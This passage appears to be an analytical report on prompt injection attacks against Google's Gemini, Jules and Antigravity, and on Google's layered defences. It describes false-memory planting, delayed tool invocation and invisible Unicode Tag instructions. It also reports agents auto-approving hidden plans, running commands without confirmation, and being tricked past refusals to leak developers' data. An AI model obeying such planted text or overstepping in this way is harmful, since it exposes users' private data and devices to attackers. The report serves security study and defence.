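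A confirmation is a much stronger safeguard than the notice Gemini already displayed. If Gemini had asked whether to remember that the user was 102 years old, the "yes" about Einstein would no longer have counted as permission. But people who often work with outside documents would see many such questions and might begin to approve them without reading. Limiting the questions to sensitive tools would reduce their number. Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter rule for memory, under which Gemini could not update the saved information after using a tool that brought in outside data. They estimate that this and other measures would reduce the risk of the memory attack from low to very low, but they did not test these measures.

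Rehberger reported delayed tool invocation to Google in November 2023 and the memory attack in December 2024, so the underlying technique still worked more than a year after his first report. In its reply to the second report, Google left open the possibility that the Gemini team would fix the flaw anyway. Rehberger promised to add any news to his post, but it records no later decision.

Google strengthened its confirmations after Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks in February 2025. In a statement printed in their paper, Google says Gemini now requires explicit approval for risky operations involving Workspace data, other applications or connected devices. The statement doesn't mention memory. SafeBreach later found that Google had blocked the original form of delayed invocation, then planted a false memory by another method. Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had blocked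 that method too.

Rehberger's attack did not fit well with Google's 2023 criterion about injections invisible to the victim, because it left a strange sentence and a notice on the screen. It fits better with the 2025 reward program, which, according to SecurityWeek, covers persistent manipulation.

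## Google's newer defences, and the invisible instructions it left in place

The confirmations that Google strengthened after Nassi and colleagues' report were one part of a broader defence. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published on 13 June, lists five protections around Gemini and a sixth inside the model. Most of them counter attacks that Rehberger or other researchers had already carried out. Google said it aimed to make attacks more difficult and expensive, which is a more modest goal than stopping them.

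### The layers around the model

When a user asks Gemini about an email or file, Google's classifiers, which are separate machine learning models, check it for malicious instructions. If they find any, Gemini either answers without the harmful part or gives no answer. In principle this protects against both the Bard leak and the false memories, because planted text can't influence a model that never receives it, but it only works if the classifiers recognise the attack. Google built them using attacks that researchers had reported to its VRP, and was still rolling them out that June.

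Google also surrounds outside content with text reminding the model to stick to the user's task and ignore any instructions in that content. These reminders are only text in the chat context, like the ban on images in Colab's system prompt, which Rehberger got around. Google's own tests later showed that the reminders can still make a model harder to mislead.

To prevent leaks through image rendering, Gemini's software blocks images from outside addresses without relying on the model's judgement. Google also checks links against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious links with a notice. The protections against image leaks originally didn't cover pages that Gemini opened itself, and Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* attributes the 2025 browsing leak partly to this gap.

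User confirmation addresses delayed tool invocation, in which Gemini took an unrelated "yes" as permission. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found and asks whether to go ahead. Finally, when one of these defences stops an attack, Gemini displays a notice with a link to a help article. The notice may make the user warier of the next attack.

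### What training the model achieved

The sixth defence is model hardening, training Gemini on examples of attacks so it learns to ignore planted instructions. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, assess how well this worked by comparing Gemini 2.0 with the hardened Gemini 2.5.

In each test, the conversation contained private information, such as a passport number, and the user asked for a summary of an email or calendar event with a planted instruction in it. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called a tool that sent the correct private information to the attacker. Software generated the planted text by repeatedly testing a version and revising it based on the model's response. Producing a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

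| How the software improved its attempts | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branched into many rewordings and kept the most promising | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Had a second model criticise each attempt | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Added random fragments of text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate across the six pairs fell from about 89% to 42%, a drop of about 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues call a 47% reduction. Hardening nearly eliminated the attacks that used random fragments but did much less against those in ordinary language, which is what Rehberger writes. One method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the training, and found that models that follow instructions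 better are sometimes easier to attack.

A warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut that 94.6% to 6.2%. A similar explanation placed before the text had helped much less in tests on Gemini 2.0, so the position of a reminder matters. But a blanket warning interferes when a user does want Gemini to send private information to someone. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may suit their simple tests too well, because each attack needed only one extra tool call. Rehberger's delayed technique is more complicated, so the 6.2% is not a good guide to how Gemini would handle it.

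The researchers also show that a company could easily overestimate its progress if it tested only old attacks. When they reused 1,799 test prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The higher rates in the table appeared only when the software could adapt its attacks to the new model, as a real attacker would. However, all these tests used the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections in Google's products. Shi and colleagues conclude that training is necessary but can't solve the problem by itself.

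### Rules about which tool may follow which

By April 2026, Google had put more of its protection into fixed rules. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a central "Policy Engine" that holds the rules for confirmations, links and tool chaining (which tools Gemini may call after which others). Such a rule might stop Gemini from searching Drive straight after it reads a stranger's email. The one-turn safeguard that Rehberger found in Bard in 2023 was an early rule of this kind, though it expired too soon.

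Fixed rules are also faster to change than a classifier or a model, which has to be retrained. Google can block a newly reported attack by editing the engine's settings. For retraining, it catalogues attacks from its own testers, the VRP and public reports, and generates variants of each. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, says Google then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without each defence, but he gives no success rates. He also says indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

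### Fourteen attacks and a blocked technique

Nassi and colleagues had tested Gemini before these defences were working or fully in place. Typically, the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the title of a planted calendar invitation into the chat context, and then thanked it. In many of the attacks, that thank-you triggered a tool call through Rehberger's delayed technique. The attacks could reach beyond the chat to Android apps and to devices in the victim's home. Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios by likelihood and by the worst financial, practical, safety or privacy harm:

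| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user through Zoom; opening the windows at home; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; turning on the boiler; switching the lights; finding the user's location |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file to the phone |
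| Low | False information in long-term memory |

The paper says 73% of its scenarios are rated high or above, but the actual figure is 10 of 14, or 71%. Some of the judgements behind the ratings are also debatable. The paper rates opening the windows as critical because someone could photograph the user at home, but it rates the danger of burglary as only severe. It proposes the worm as an extension of the email theft but does not demonstrate it.

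Even so, most of the attacks worked on the real product, and the researchers recorded them on video. In a statement that Nassi and colleagues reproduce on their website, Google called the techniques "theoretical", which understates what they could do, but it treated the report as urgent. Google said it had moved existing security work forward and then rerun the original attacks with numerous variations to check its fixes.

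When SafeBreach tried the delayed technique again, Gemini refused every time. This is the best independent evidence that Google had dealt with the original attack. A variant still worked, including against Gemini's memory, until Google improved its content classifier. SafeBreach reported the variant on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed the fix on 14 November.

SafeBreach remains critical of the design because an attacker still only has to make planted text look legitimate enough. Google's latest fix relies on a classifier, so it may not stop the next variant.

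### Text that people cannot see

Invisible instructions are a simpler problem in one respect, because Google could remove the characters that carry them. Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer a number, has a block of 128 numbers called Tags, from U+E0000 to U+E007F. It includes an invisible counterpart for each letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) explains that software is officially supposed to display nothing for these characters.

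Tag characters are invisible to a person reading a message, but the model receives their numeric codes along with those of the visible text. Many models have learned to connect the Tag codes with the normal alphabet. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that several leading models process the characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. Rehberger and Riley Goodside, another prompt injection researcher, drew attention to this in January 2024. Rehberger called the technique ASCII smuggling, after ASCII, the older standard for English characters.

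Tag characters are invisible, so a user can't find instructions written in them by reading the document. This removes a weakness in Rehberger's other attacks, such as the one using the Einstein document, where a careful user could have found the instructions by reading it first.

Rehberger reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2024. Google accepted it as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. Gemini was not yet very good at reading hidden text, but in 2025 Rehberger found that Gemini 2.5 often followed hidden instructions. Google had not blocked the invisible characters in the model or in the API, the interface through which other programs use it. Every product built on Gemini was therefore vulnerable unless its developers removed the characters themselves.

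### Hidden orders in Jules

A developer can give Jules, Google's programming agent, an issue (a post about a problem with the code) from the code-hosting site GitHub. On a public project, strangers can usually write issues too.

In Rehberger's demonstration, the visible text of an issue contained a request for a harmless comment in the program. Tag characters in the same issue contained hidden instructions for Jules to add another function, then compile and run the code. Jules wrote a plan, approved it automatically and followed all the hidden instructions. The added function only printed a message, but an attacker could have requested a way into the system. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a newer feature that let developers assign an issue by adding a label. When they did, Jules copied the issue's full text, including the hidden characters.

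Jules didn't always follow invisible instructions, and Rehberger gives no success rate. The plan also listed the extra function, so a developer who read it closely could have stopped the work, though this safeguard is weaker when the plan is approved automatically. Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and published it in August, after Jules had left its trial phase. He had seen no fix by then. He advises developers not to give Jules private code or passwords, or issues from people they don't trust.

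### Antigravity and its five inherited problems

Antigravity, which Google released in November 2025, came out of a deal in which Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the code of Windsurf, an existing product. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, so he checked whether they were still there. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five problems:

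1. **Running commands.** By default, the model decided whether a command was safe to run without asking the developer. Planted text could make it download and run an attacker's program.
2. **Hidden instructions.** Gemini followed Tag characters in source code and other material, and Rehberger found Gemini 3 "exceptional" at reading them.
3. **No confirmation for connected tools.** Antigravity could call tools from outside services, such as a task tracker, without asking the developer.
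4. **Leaks through web requests.** The agent could read a file of passwords and keys, then send its contents to an attacker by opening a web address.
5. **Leaks through images.** An image rendering leak could send out the contents of the same file.

The problems were worse when combined. Rehberger put invisible instructions in a ticket in Linear, a task tracker. When a developer had Antigravity fetch the ticket, the hidden text could take control of the agent and run commands on the developer's computer. The developer could have read the ticket and all of the project's code without seeing anything wrong.

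Models sometimes refused to download and run a program, but Rehberger eventually used a few tricks to get past this with both Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Antigravity also offered. So hardening Gemini alone would not have solved the first problem. Requiring confirmation before each risky command would have been more dependable, and developers could turn that requirement on.

The link with Windsurf explains much of this, though the hidden-text problem came from Gemini itself. Magid and Kupchik (2026), in *The Space Race*, later found the internal name of Windsurf's coding agent still in Antigravity's software. It's harder to explain why Google released the product with flaws that Windsurf had known about for six months. Rehberger guesses that the launch surprised Google's security team. Google published its page of known issues only after researchers began sending reports.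 According to Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, Google marked another researcher's report as "intended behavior".

### The dispute over FireTail's report

Hidden text also worked on the ordinary Gemini assistant. The security company FireTail tested six chatbots in 2025 and found that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek read Tag characters, while ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot appeared to remove them. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, FireTail's researcher vict0ni describes a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting", which Gemini read out as "Meeting. It is optional." Other hidden text replaced the meeting's description, link and organiser's name. The victim did not have to accept the invitation for this to work.

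FireTail reported this on 18 September 2025, and Google decided to take no action, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. Google reasoned that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*.

Google has a point about the calendar example. The hidden text made Gemini give false information, but the user still had to believe it and click the link or attend the meeting. Scammers can also write false invitations in ordinary letters.

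FireTail objects that Gemini can act as well as generate text. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* quotes FireTail's warning that hidden commands in an email could make an assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and send it out. FireTail's calendar test did not show this, and Gemini's confirmations might prevent it. But Rehberger had already shown that hidden text could make Jules run code without deceiving the user. FireTail's example may be "only social engineering", but that is a poor reason to leave the hidden characters readable by a model that also powers coding agents.

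A simple program can remove every Tag character, even though no program can reliably remove every malicious sentence. The usual excuse for not fixing prompt injection therefore doesn't apply here. Ordinary writing rarely needs Tag characters, except in a few emoji such as the flags of Scotland and Wales. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) recommends deleting them before the text reaches the model. This would not stop visible attacks, but it would let people check the same text that Gemini reads.

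Graves also tested how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models followed invisible text, by hiding a different answer inside trivia questions. Without a tool for running code or any hint about the hidden message, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With both, Claude Opus 4 gave the answer hidden in Tag characters in every test, while GPT-5.2 almost never did. Graves didn't test Gemini, so his results can't be compared directly with Rehberger's demonstrations, but they suggest that a model can often read hidden text without spontaneously acting on it, and that access to tools increases the danger.

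Even if Tag characters were deleted, attackers could hide messages in other invisible characters. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, Rehberger encodes whole messages with just two of them. Models generally need more help to decode these messages, whereas many read Tag characters as instructions without being told how.

### What changed in 2026

Google has fixed two flaws in Antigravity since Rehberger's report, but neither involved Tag characters. One was a prompt injection flaw in the file search tool that let attackers run code even in the restrictive "Strict Mode", according to *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in "Antigravity"*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team. The other, which Magid and Kupchik had reported and Google fixed in January 2026, exposed users' login tokens to other people on the same network.

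Leaks also continued. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described instructions in a web page's title, written to look like an error log with recovery steps. When a developer sent Antigravity to the page, the agent could follow the steps and leak data from the developer's computer.

There is less evidence on invisible text. In January 2026, FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* reported that Gemini was still susceptible to a related trick that hides instructions in an emoji, while ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were not. Gavish's account of Google's defences that April doesn't mention invisible characters. Rehberger's findings on Tag characters cover models up to Gemini 3, and it is unclear whether Gemini 4 or Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, treats them differently.
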